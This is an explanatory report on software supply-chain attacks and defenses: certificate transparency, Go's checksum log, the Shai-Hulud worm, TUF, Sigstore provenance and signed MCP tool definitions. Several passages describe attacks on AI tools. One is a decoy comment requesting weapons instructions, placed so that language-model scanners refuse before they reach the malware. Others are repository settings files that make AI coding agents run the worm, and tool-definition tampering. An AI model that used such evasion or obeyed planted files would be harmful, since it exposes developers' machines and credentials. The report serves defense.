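Cloudflare runs a free public service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. When a device contacts it over an encrypted connection, the service proves its identity with a certificate. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Anyone with the private key to one of them could have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina, seen which sites their users looked up, and returned false addresses.

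Fina said it had issued the certificates to test its own systems and had made an error when entering the addresses. The certificates include names such as test1.hr and a fictional company called TEST D.D., which fits this explanation. Fina revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven went unrevoked for 9 to 102 days. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a Mozilla mailing list on September 3, 2025, noted that three were still valid that day.

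Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, so anyone could have found them. The first public alarm that Cloudflare lists is a post on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. People reported the problem through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies, on September 2 and again early on September 3, but Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. Later on September 3, they noticed a message on a public mailing list and replied within 34 minutes, about 31 hours after the first HackerOne report.

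Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and control of the victim's connection to 1.1.1.1. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Fina says it destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare cannot confirm this. Cloudflare also found no signs in past internet routing records that someone had diverted traffic from 1.1.1.1, but it has no reliable way to detect interception close to a user.

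The discovery also depended on Fina happening to log the certificates. Browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, but most programs that look up addresses do not check for it. Unlogged certificates would have worked just as well against those programs, and nobody could have found them by searching the logs.

### Why Cloudflare's monitor sent no alert

Cloudflare gives three reasons for not noticing the certificates. Its monitoring system failed to send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters could not separate suspicious certificates from those it had ordered itself, and there were too many for staff to review by hand. And because the alerts were noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its domains.

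The system would have produced less noise if it had raised an alarm only for certificates from authorities that Cloudflare did not use. The genuine certificate reproduced in Cloudflare's account came from DigiCert. Under this rule, all twelve Fina certificates would have stood out, provided that the system could read IP addresses.

The missing alerts were also a clue that the monitoring was broken, because a working monitor would have reported Cloudflare's genuine certificate for 1.1.1.1, which took effect on January 2, 2025. However, a broken monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report, since neither sends alerts.

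Some other monitoring services also did not search IP addresses. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) examined five services for searching the logs. One of them, crt.sh, searched IP addresses, but the SSLMate, Google and Facebook services searched only the fields that normally hold domain names. The Fina certificate that Cloudflare printed lists 1.1.1.1 only as an IP address, so a search of just the domain fields would have missed it.

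### Go's checksum database

A log of software can record the exact contents of each release instead of who vouched for a name. Go's log does this for the language's shared packages, which are called modules. Each Go project has a file named go.sum, which stores the hash of every module it uses. This protects later downloads, but the first download of each version is trust on first use. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, suggested publishing what amounts to one go.sum file for all public modules, in a transparency log. It works as follows:

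1. A programmer adds a module, and Go's command-line program downloads the code. By default, the code comes from Google's mirror, a server that keeps copies of the versions people have requested.
2. The program asks the log, called the checksum database, for the hash of that version. If the log has no entry, its server fetches the code and adds one.
3. The program checks that the entry is in the log and that the log is consistent with what it saw before.
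4. It compares the log's hash with the hash of the downloaded code. If they match, it writes the hash to go.sum. If they differ, or the database has no answer, it stops.

*Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched* (Hockman, 2019) announced that Go would do this by default from version 1.13, so programmers would not have to install or configure anything.

Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Module authors therefore don't need signing keys, which thieves could steal, and they can't change a version after its first use. But code can meet this definition without being safe or coming from the author the user expects.

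Some checks of the log need no judgment. *Verifying Go Reproducible Builds* describes Source Spotter, an independent program that watches the log for new releases of Go's own compiler and related tools. It rebuilds each release from the published source code and compares the result with the logged hash. Every release since Go 1.21.0 has matched. A mismatch would be a clear warning, but comparing hashes can't expose a malicious module, because its logged hash is correct.

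### The false BoltDB module

BoltDB is a database that Go programmers build into their own software, and 8,367 other packages depend on it. Its developers have archived the project and no longer update it. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025), published by the security company Socket, describes how an attacker imitated the real module, github.com/boltdb/bolt, by creating github.com/boltdb-go/bolt.

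The attacker's version 1.3.1 entered Google's mirror in November 2021. When a program that used it opened a database, the module connected to the attacker's server and ran any command the server sent. Once the mirror had a copy, the attacker moved the version's tag on GitHub to clean code. People who inspected the project there saw nothing wrong, while Go's normal tools kept installing the backdoored copy.

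Socket discovered the module in early 2025, more than three years later. Boychenko does not say how many people installed it, and Google does not publish usage statistics for its mirror. The Go vulnerability database's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed the module as malicious on February 5, the day after Socket's article. By February 7, Google had removed it from the mirror and it was also gone from GitHub, according to TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*.

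Go's log worked as intended. Every user of version 1.3.1 got the same code, and the attacker could not quietly replace it or send a different version to one victim. The entry was public the whole time. But the log does not show that boltdb-go has no connection with BoltDB, or that the code contains a backdoor. The security company BoostSecurity writes in *Don't Go with the flaw* that Go's ecosystem guarantees "integrity, not trust".

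Boychenko says the attacker exploited the mirror's permanent copies. Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, instead blames GitHub's website, which shows the code a tag currently points to without checking it against the log. Both have a point. The stored copy did prolong the attack, because without the mirror, new users would have received the clean code once the tag was moved. But it also preserved the evidence, and a reviewer who downloaded the module with Go would have seen the backdoored code.

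A program that compared the hash of version 1.3.1 on GitHub with the hash in the log would have found a mismatch at any time after the attacker moved the tag, without having to detect malware. Valsorda says Go's developers are working on a command that makes this comparison for a local copy of a project. The comparison would also flag packages whose authors moved a tag to correct a mistake, so someone would still have to look at the code.

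### Why so few people read the logs

Reading an entire log means processing a lot of data. In late 2018, even the smallest set of certificate logs that Li and colleagues thought a monitor had to follow grew by about 5 million entries, or 28 gigabytes, a day. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of new entries across the logs at about 15 million a day in 2022.

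The people who do this work put in all the effort, while many others benefit. Those who reported the Fina certificates protected every user of 1.1.1.1 whose device trusted Fina, but had no way to charge them. Economists would expect too little of this work to be done, and in the Fina case 18 months passed before anyone reported the certificates.

A name's owner has a stronger reason to check the log, but only for names they know about, and a look-alike name has no owner until an attacker registers it. Using letters alone, there are 332 ways to change, add or remove one letter in "boltdb". BoltDB's developers could have watched all of them and still missed "boltdb-go", which adds three characters.

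Some genuine package names have no one watching them either. In November 2025, BoostSecurity searched Google's mirror for modules under deleted GitHub accounts, whose names a stranger might be able to register again. It found 63,386 potentially hijackable packages, and public projects still depended on 9,571 of the repositories it identified. Fewer are at risk because GitHub blocks some old names from being reused. The four most widely used were all blocked, and the most popular one still open to registration had 124 public projects depending on it. If a stranger took over such a name and published a new version, the log would record it as an ordinary release.

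Even an owner who watches the right names gets mostly routine alerts. A company that has 2,000 names and replaces each certificate every 60 days would get about 33 alerts a day, or some 18,000 in 18 months. If an authority wrongly issued twelve certificates in that time, as Fina did, they would make up fewer than one alert in 1,500. The company could filter out the routine alerts by checking each one against a list of certificates it had ordered, but every department would have to keep that list up to date.

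### How complete certificate monitors are

Most website owners use a monitoring service because they cannot download the logs themselves. To test these services, Li and colleagues searched five of them for certificates belonging to 6,000 websites. No complete list of certificates existed to compare against, so the researchers combined the results from all five and counted how much of that total each one lacked. Sun and colleagues later queried six services for certificates from about 4,000 websites every day for 52 days in early 2020.

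| Service | Missing for the 1,000 most popular sites, 2018 | Missing for sites ranked 500,000 to 1 million, 2019 | Missing at least once in 52 days, 2020 | Missing every time, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
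| Entrust | Not tested | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The 2018 figures look alarming partly because they count certificates rather than websites, which gives a few huge sites a lot of weight. crt.sh returned incomplete results for 104 of the 982 popular sites that had certificates. Every service returned much more complete results for small sites, which have far fewer certificates.

Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, disputes the figures for his company in *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), a discussion of this research. Ayer says the researchers read only the first page of multi-page results, counted certificates that browsers would not accept, and could not produce a single valid certificate that SSLMate had truly missed. He adds that they used some of his corrections, but the published figure still includes certificates for four very large domains that SSLMate does not search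 by default. Ayer has a financial interest in the result, but the 2020 data support him. Sun and colleagues found no bugs in SSLMate, and every certificate it missed arrived late or fell within a search that returned an explicit error.

Ayer's criticism doesn't cover the other services. Sun and colleagues found 14 likely faults across the services they tested, and an attacker could have used some of them. Entrust's search, for example, was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would have missed a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", although browsers treat the two names as identical. Facebook's service lost certificates between pages of results. Facebook fixed that fault in September 2020, and Google fixed another, so the table doesn't reliably describe the same services today.

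Delay was more common than permanent loss. SSLMate and Google returned almost all delayed certificates within two days, crt.sh within six and Censys within 15. An attacker who needs a false certificate for only a few hours could finish the attack before most of these services showed the certificate.

### Who could do the reading

Owners can monitor their own names at little cost. The GopherWatch service notifies subscribers when someone uploads a new version of a Go module. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes similar software for signed packages, which anyone with a GitHub project can run, though no one then offered it as a ready-made alert service. Monitoring works best when a thief publishes under a genuine name, because the owner knows that no release was due. Cloudflare's failure is evidence that even an expert owner can neglect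 this, and the false BoltDB name had no legitimate owner to monitor it.

With a paid service, domain owners don't have to follow the logs themselves. Sun and colleagues calculated that a search at SSLMate cost heavy users about $0.002. In the same discussion as Ayer, Matt Palmer argued that customers should rely on their contracts, which can require complete results. But customers do not know which certificates a service has missed. They can test it by ordering certificates for unused names they own and waiting for the alerts. When Li and colleagues did this with 102 certificates, four of the five services returned all of them within eight hours, while Facebook's still lacked 21 after about four weeks.

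Customers can also compare services. Sun and colleagues' program took less than three minutes to check an average site on all six. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyzes a stricter design based on receipts. Under that design, an owner who discovers a false certificate could test whether the monitor had failed to react to it. Neither method helps with look-alike names, which customers would have to think of in advance.

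Registries and the companies that maintain lists of trusted certificate authorities can act for all their users at once. Microsoft blocked the Fina certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, while Fina took about 18 hours to revoke the last of them. Cloudflare wants every list of trusted authorities to require logging. Chrome's requirement would not have covered Fina, because Chrome did not trust Fina. For Go modules, Google told TechRadar that it was working on automatic analysis of what a module's code can do. A database module that runs commands from a remote server should stand out in such an analysis, but Google had hosted the false BoltDB for more than three years without noticing. A registry that removed every suspicious name would also remove honest projects, since the original BoltDB is archived and programmers have good reasons to publish their own versions. Boychenko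 found another look-alike, bolt-db/bolt, that contained no malicious code, and asked Google to remove it anyway.

Bounties would pay outsiders to search the logs. The Fina case is only weak evidence for them, because the HackerOne reports show that strangers will look and report, but not that payment would bring more reports. The case also shows that the main obstacle is sorting the reports. Cloudflare twice failed to recognize a correct one, and if a reward brought in more reports, good and bad, its staff would have even more to sort. A bounty also needs a sponsor, and an archived project like BoltDB is unlikely to have one.

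Language models could read the code of every new module, regardless of who owns its name. Socket says its AI scanner identified the false BoltDB, and the scanner's explanation correctly describes a hidden connection that runs commands without checking them. The attacker had disguised the server's address as ordinary-looking numbers with names like `MaxMemSize`, which a search for known addresses would miss. Go's log makes such scanning more useful because every user receives the same code that the scanner examines, so a finding applies to all of them.

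However, the evidence is a single success reported by the company that sells the scanner. Boychenko does not report how often the scanner misses malware or flags harmless code, nor when it first examined the module, which had been public since 2021. Scanners can also be fooled, as they were by AIR's fake agent skill, and attackers can test their code against commercial scanners before publishing it.

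## When a signing key or publishing account is stolen: TUF, Sigstore and the Shai-Hulud worm

The attacker behind the false BoltDB module had to invent a similar name and wait for programmers to choose it by mistake. Someone who steals a publisher's key or account can release new versions under the genuine name, and many projects install them automatically. Since September 2025, a self-spreading program named Shai-Hulud has done this to hundreds of packages at a time. Two systems can limit the damage from such thefts. The Update Framework (TUF) divides authority among several keys, so a thief with only one can do little. Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with ones that last minutes, and records the signatures in a public log.

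### How the worm spreads

Shai-Hulud, named after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*, repeats the same cycle on each machine it reaches:

1. A programmer or an automated build system installs an infected package, and the malicious code runs.
2. The code searches the machine for passwords and access tokens, the strings of characters that let a program log in to a service.
3. It sends what it finds to the attackers.
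4. If it finds a token for publishing packages, it looks up the other packages the victim maintains, adds itself to them and publishes them as new versions.

The registry accepts these versions because the token is valid.

Later variants have more ways to spread. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes one that copies itself to every computer the victim can log in to remotely. It also adds settings files to the victim's code repositories, so a colleague who opens an affected repository in Claude Code or Cursor runs the worm without installing anything. It collects access keys for both AI coding tools and cloud services.

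Tool servers for agents can pick up an infected package indirectly. In September 2025, a week before the worm appeared, an attacker took over one npm account and published malicious versions of 18 popular packages. Several of these were indirect dependencies of the official MCP SDK for JavaScript. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* estimates that a "significant percentage" of npm-based MCP servers were at risk, but gives no number.

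### The waves so far

| Wave | Registry | Packages infected |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | npm | More than 500 |
| Second wave, November 2025 | npm | Nearly 800 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | npm and PyPI | 172 |
| Miasma, June 2026 | npm | At least 57 |
| Hades, June 2026 | PyPI | 37 |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | npm | More than 440 |

The first two figures come from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security company Datadog. For May, VentureBeat cites the company Mend, which counted 403 malicious versions of those 172 packages within 48 hours. The affected packages included some from the French AI company Mistral. SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks* gives the Miasma figure and reports that this variant first appeared in 32 Red Hat packages on June 1.

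SecurityWeek also reports that TeamPCP, which it names as the worm's author, released the source code in mid-May, and that others soon began copying it. The names in the table therefore refer to related code, and different attackers may be behind the later waves.

Counts of the same wave can differ widely. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports over 400 packages, and OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports more than 440. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a figure about three times as high, possibly because it counts infected versions separately. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's title reflect the packages' normal popularity and are a poor guide to how many people received a malicious version.

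The worm was still active in the fall. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September the security company Aikido found a known version of the worm in four new npm releases. On October 8 an attacker published an infected version (0.5.144) of the official npm package of Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company.

### The packages with MCP in their names

The Hades variant reached PyPI in two waves. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists the 18 packages in the second wave, which came on June 8. Five have names that combine a well-known AI tool or company with "MCP": tiktoken-mcp, instructor-mcp, langchain-core-mcp, openai-mcp and ray-mcp-server.

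It is unclear whether users had any reason to trust these five. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1075* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1069* (2026) state that someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of tiktoken-mcp and instructor-mcp, respectively. But OSV's *MAL-2026-5326* (2026), which relies on Amazon's package scanner, describes tiktoken-mcp as an imitation of OpenAI's tiktoken package, with the same description, author name and project address. Socket also thinks several of the MCP packages were bait. Both accounts could be true if the thief used a stolen account to publish under a new, misleading name.

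The distinction affects which defenses apply, because a look-alike package, like the false BoltDB, has no genuine owner to notice unplanned releases. Six bioinformatics packages in the same wave were real projects with existing users, and are the clearer examples of stolen credentials.

The attackers also tried to mislead AI scanners. The worm's main file begins with a long comment asking for instructions on making biological and nuclear weapons. The comment has no effect when the file runs, but a language model reading from the top may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. Socket notes that conventional scanning methods still work.

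### How long malicious versions stayed available

| Package | Time from publication to removal or quarantine |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx (March 2026) | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| TanStack, 42 packages (May 2026) | Several hours |
| Six bioinformatics packages (June 2026) | 3 to 23 minutes |

In the first two cases, attackers obtained publishing tokens through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised, rather than through the self-spreading worm. Like the worm, they then used stolen credentials to publish. Google's researchers attribute a series of such attacks between February and May 2026 to TeamPCP.

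LiteLLM is a popular Python package for sending requests to different language models. According to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. All versions together normally get roughly 1,700 downloads a minute, and PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations fetched the newest version. Many of the downloads probably came from automated builds, so the number of affected organizations was lower, but a lock file would have protected any of them.

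It took 1 hour 19 minutes for anyone to report LiteLLM and another 1 hour 12 minutes for PyPI to quarantine it. Endor Labs, Raj's company, reported the bioinformatics packages through a channel for trusted researchers, whose reports can trigger an automatic quarantine. The times in Raj's article imply that PyPI blocked each one within 23 minutes. The worm had already collected data from victims by then, and the attackers' GitHub account began receiving stolen files about 20 minutes after the first release.

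### How TUF divides authority

A publisher with one signing key has a single point of failure. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, proposed to split the job of approving updates among separate roles. Their design became TUF. It has four main roles, each of which signs a small file:

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | Typical time to expiry |
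|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, with several people | About a year |
| Targets | The name, length and hash of each approved file | Offline | Months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Often on a server | Days or weeks |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | On a server | About a day |

An offline key is kept on a device with no network connection, such as a hardware token in a safe, so malware on a server or laptop can't copy it. The timestamp key has to be online because it is needed for signing every day.

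A client that wants an update starts with the root file that came with its software. It checks for a newer root, then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in turn. At each step it checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. Finally, it downloads the file and compares its hash with the one in the targets list.

The targets role can also delegate. A registry could let Postmark's key approve files whose names begin with "postmark-" and nothing else. Someone who stole that key could sign a malicious Postmark package but could not sign anyone else's packages.

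### What a thief gains from each stolen key

Suppose version 1.4 of a tool server has a security flaw that version 1.5 fixes. An attacker who controls a user's connection may try to keep the user on 1.4. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because the publisher's signature on 1.4 is still valid.

In a replay attack, the attacker offers the old targets list to a client that has already seen the new one. The snapshot role blocks this because a client that has accepted list number 12 refuses a snapshot that refers to list number 11.

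In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the client the same outdated files, so the client can't detect that version 1.5 exists. The timestamp role limits how long this can go on because its metadata expires. If the last timestamp the client receives expires on June 2, the client rejects it on June 3. TUF can't deliver the missing update while the connection is blocked, but the user gets an error instead of a false assurance that the software is current.

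A thief who has stolen keys can do more:

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new releases by signing an old snapshot as current | The other files expire, and clients refuse to go backward |
| Snapshot | Nothing alone | Clients need a matching timestamp |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide releases, or combine lists that never belonged together | Clients still need a valid targets signature for every file |
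| Targets | Approve a malicious file | It reaches clients only if a snapshot and timestamp include the new list |
| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Deliver malicious files | The root holders can replace the keys |
| Enough root keys | Replace every other key and deliver anything | Users need a new root from another source |

A stolen targets key is less limited in a public registry than the table shows. A registry's server adds new releases to the snapshot automatically, so it would also add one signed with a publisher's stolen delegated key. The snapshot and timestamp roles protect users from a dishonest mirror or network, but not from a malicious upload.

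### Three keys out of five

TUF lets any role require several signatures. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any particular key in a year. A role with one key then fails 5% of the time. If the role needs signatures from three of five keys, the thief must steal at least three. There are ten ways to pick three keys from five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the probability is:

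10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

This is about 0.12%, or one in 860. The role also keeps working if its holders lose two of the keys.

Without a threshold, extra keys increase the risk. If any one of five keys were enough to sign, and each had a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief would get at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Many packages work this way because each maintainer can publish alone. TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages for building websites, had seven maintainers with publishing rights. At 5% each, the chance of a thief getting at least one account would be about 30%.

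The 0.12% figure holds only if the thefts are independent. If there is also a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five keys at once, the role fails about 1.1% of the time, nearly ten times as often. Shai-Hulud could be such an event for a team that keeps its keys on laptops, because the worm spreads through the repositories and remote logins that colleagues share. Thefts would be much closer to independent if the keys were on hardware tokens that their owners plug in only to sign.

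### TUF on PyPI

In 2020, Python's developers accepted PEP 458, a plan to use TUF on PyPI. PyPI would sign its own lists of packages, keeping the root keys offline and the keys for day-to-day releases on its servers. A companion proposal, PEP 480, would let projects sign their releases with their own keys, but it is still a draft.

PyPI had deployed neither plan by 2025. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reviews the protections that registries had added by July 2026. For PyPI, it lists only a 14-day limit on adding files to a release.

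PEP 458 would not have stopped Shai-Hulud. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and the bioinformatics packages came from valid accounts, so PyPI's server would have signed them within moments of upload. PEP 458 protects users if an attacker alters files on a mirror or on the network that delivers them, which the worm did not need to do.

PEP 480 could have stopped these releases if the maintainers had kept their signing keys off the infected machines, because a thief with only an upload token could not have signed for the project. However, maintainers would have to sign by hand, and many projects automate their releases to save effort. Projects with one maintainer could not require signatures from several people. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so probably only a minority of them would adopt a scheme that requires careful key handling.

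### Sigstore: signing without a key to keep

Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the long-lived key. Signing a package works as follows:

1. The publisher's program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. An automated build instead uses an identity token, a short-lived digital pass that GitHub issues to that build.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts ten minutes.
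4. The program signs the package's hash and deletes the private key.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receives a proof that the log includes them.

A user's software later checks the signature, the log proof and evidence that the signing happened within those ten minutes. The log works like the certificate logs browsers rely on. The user must also specify whose signature to expect, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own identity, and a check that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's.

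With Sigstore, no signing key remains on the publisher's laptop for a thief to steal later, but an attacker who controls the publisher's login, or the build while it is running, can request a certificate and sign. The signature is recorded in Rekor, a public log, so the publisher can discover it by monitoring the log for its own name. That monitoring can easily fail, as Cloudflare's experience with its certificates shows.

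Sigstore clients learn which keys belong to Fulcio and Rekor from a TUF repository whose root requires signatures from three of five key holders.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

npm and PyPI use the same kind of identity token to accept uploads. In trusted publishing, a project's owner tells the registry which GitHub repository and which workflow, or automated build procedure, may publish a package. When that workflow runs, it presents GitHub's identity token, and the registry gives it permission to publish for a few minutes. The project no longer has to store a publishing token that works for months or years.

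Stored tokens were the weakness in several of these attacks. PyPI (2025) reported that the November wave had exposed long-lived PyPI tokens that projects had saved in their GitHub settings. PyPI revoked the ones that were still valid and found no evidence of misuse. After the attacks in March, LiteLLM and Telnyx switched to trusted publishing.

Builds that publish this way can also produce provenance, a signed statement that identifies the repository, workflow and code version behind a package. npm and PyPI use Sigstore to sign these statements. Provenance helps users spot a release that did not come from the project's normal build. For example, the malicious bioinformatics packages matched no code, tag or release on GitHub. The attackers had uploaded them directly, with a program that Python developers don't normally use for publishing.

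Missing provenance is a clear warning only if the earlier releases had it. Raj advises the six projects to adopt trusted publishing, which suggests they still relied on stored tokens. If so, a user who required provenance would have rejected the genuine releases too. The usual installers accept packages without provenance by default, so most users would see no warning either way.

### TanStack: a malicious package with valid provenance

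TanStack used trusted publishing and provenance, and its attackers stole no npm token. They instead took control of the build that was allowed to publish. traeai's *Postmortem* reprints an account by Tanner Linsley of TanStack, which gives the steps on May 11, 2026 (all times are UTC):

1. At about 10:49, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside copy of the repository. GitHub automatically ran a workflow that measured the size of the result. TanStack had set up this workflow in a way that let an outsider's code run with access to the project's shared cache, a store of downloaded files that speeds up later builds.
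2. By 11:29, the attacker's code had saved malicious files in the cache, under the label that the release workflow would look for.
3. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the proposed changes and closed the request. The page now showed a request that changed nothing.
4. At 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, genuine change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the files from the cache.
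5. The malicious code read the memory of the build machine, extracted the identity token and published packages directly to npm.

The attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, the first at 19:20 and the second at 19:26, during another release run. SLSA (2026), which defines widely used security levels for software builds, notes that the provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A user who checked only these details would have accepted the packages.

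#### A dispute over levels

Early reports made the failure look broader than it was. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, and VentureBeat both described the packages as having valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA says npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. At that level, a hosted build service signs the provenance, but builds don't have to be isolated from each other. The attacker tampered with another build's cache and reached the key that signs provenance, both of which Level 3 forbids.

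SLSA has a reputation to protect, but its claim that a Level 3 builder would have blocked this route follows from the published rules. The packages show that Level 2 provenance can be accurate for a hijacked build. Even Level 3 doesn't establish that the source code is harmless.

#### Clues outside the signature

The malicious files broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and failed. Yet new packages appeared on npm while it was running. According to SLSA, an alarm for packages published during a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes, although standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether the run succeeded. A more careful attacker would have kept the tests working, and Linsley acknowledges that TanStack was lucky.

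Independent rebuilding is harder to evade. A second party builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the results. Because the malicious files were in TanStack's cache and not its source code, a clean build would have produced a different package. The comparison only works for software whose builds give identical results each time.

Someone outside the project noticed the attack first. The postmortem's summary gives the time of the public report as within 20 minutes, but its timeline lists it at around 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts set up for its own releases. A monitor that watched Rekor or npm for releases under TanStack's name could have notified the maintainers at 19:20.

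PyPI suggests that projects require a person to approve each release. Approval might not have helped if it covered the entire workflow, because the maintainers had accepted genuine changes and would have had no reason to refuse. It would help more if testing and publishing ran separately, with no shared cache, and the person approved only the finished package.

### What each framework shows

TUF could have blocked the malicious TanStack packages if the maintainers had signed each release with offline keys, because the attacker controlled a build machine but not anyone's hardware token. If TanStack had stored a TUF key where its workflow could use it, the malicious code could have used that key too, and clients would have seen a properly signed release.

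| Attack | Sigstore provenance | TUF |
|---|---|---|
| Thief uploads with a stolen token, as with LiteLLM | Missing, which users notice only if they require it | Valid if the registry signs; missing signature if maintainers sign offline |
| Thief hijacks the build, as with TanStack | Valid, with the correct repository and workflow | Valid if the build can sign; missing signature if maintainers sign offline |
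| Attacker replays an old release with a known flaw | Valid, because the old signature was genuine | Clients reject files older than those they have seen |

The worm has since automated the TanStack method. The code that Raj examined can use a build's identity token to obtain a Fulcio certificate, write its own provenance statement for an infected package and submit it to Rekor. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that the variant in the Tensorlake package also generates valid Sigstore provenance as it spreads. This works only when the worm runs inside a build that is allowed to request an identity token. On an ordinary laptop, it has to use stored credentials.

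The certificates are genuine, although Raj calls these statements forged. The worm can put anything in the statement, but Fulcio copies the repository, workflow and run from GitHub's token into the certificate. A user who checks the certificate can correctly identify which run signed the package, and an investigator can look that run up.

### Withdrawing a stolen credential or a bad release

In TUF, the holders of the targets key can withdraw a malicious release by publishing a new list without it, and clients stop accepting the release once they refresh. Holders of the root key can replace a stolen key in the same way. Rekor's entries are permanent, so the signature on a malicious package remains valid even after someone discovers the problem. Users then depend on the registry to remove the package, or on a database such as OSV to list it.

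Removal can be slow when the publisher can't do it alone. npm does not let publishers delete versions that other packages depend on, and this rule covered nearly all of TanStack's. The maintainers began marking them as deprecated about 100 minutes after the first upload, but had to ask npm's staff to remove the files. Linsley says this left people able to install them for hours longer. Copies elsewhere can last longer. Five days after the ChainDrop outbreak, OX Security found five GitHub repositories still distributing infected code.

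Revoking a stolen token is normally the first step after a theft, but with several variants of the worm it can cause further damage. Cloudsmith describes a background program that keeps checking whether the victim's stolen GitHub token still works and deletes the user's home directory if it does not. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) and Cross both report this danger in the Tensorlake version. Victims therefore need to isolate the infected machine and stop the program before they revoke the token, which gives the thief more time to use it.

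## Signatures and public logs for agent tools: ETDI and related proposals

The protections on npm and PyPI apply to packages. A remote tool server sends its definitions straight to the client, so no registry or build system has a file to sign. Several projects propose signing the definitions themselves. Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler published an early proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in June 2025.

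### How ETDI works

Under *ETDI*, a tool's provider signs a document containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. The client gets the provider's public key separately, for example from the maker of the host application. When a definition arrives, the client takes these steps before the model sees the tool:

1. It checks the signature. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block it.
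2. It looks for a version that the user approved earlier. If there is none, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the number is the same but the content has a different hash, it records possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the number is lower, the client's settings decide what happens.
6. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

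The permissions can be scopes in OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. In the extended form of ETDI, an identity provider (a service that vouches for accounts) issues a signed token that ties the tool and its version to a list of scopes. A calendar tool needs a new scope before it can start editing events, which requires a new version and therefore a new approval. A further optional layer checks each call against rules about the user, the file or the order in which the agent calls its tools.

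A client with an ordinary hash pin also asks again when a definition changes. The signature helps when an intruder controls the server but not the provider's key, because the client can reject the altered definition without asking a user who might approve it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker would own the key and could sign both descriptions, so the user would still have to judge the new text. The fourth step is also weak, because the published procedure lets the user approve a tool whose content has changed under an old version number. If that content has a valid signature, the provider or a key thief has broken the versioning rule.

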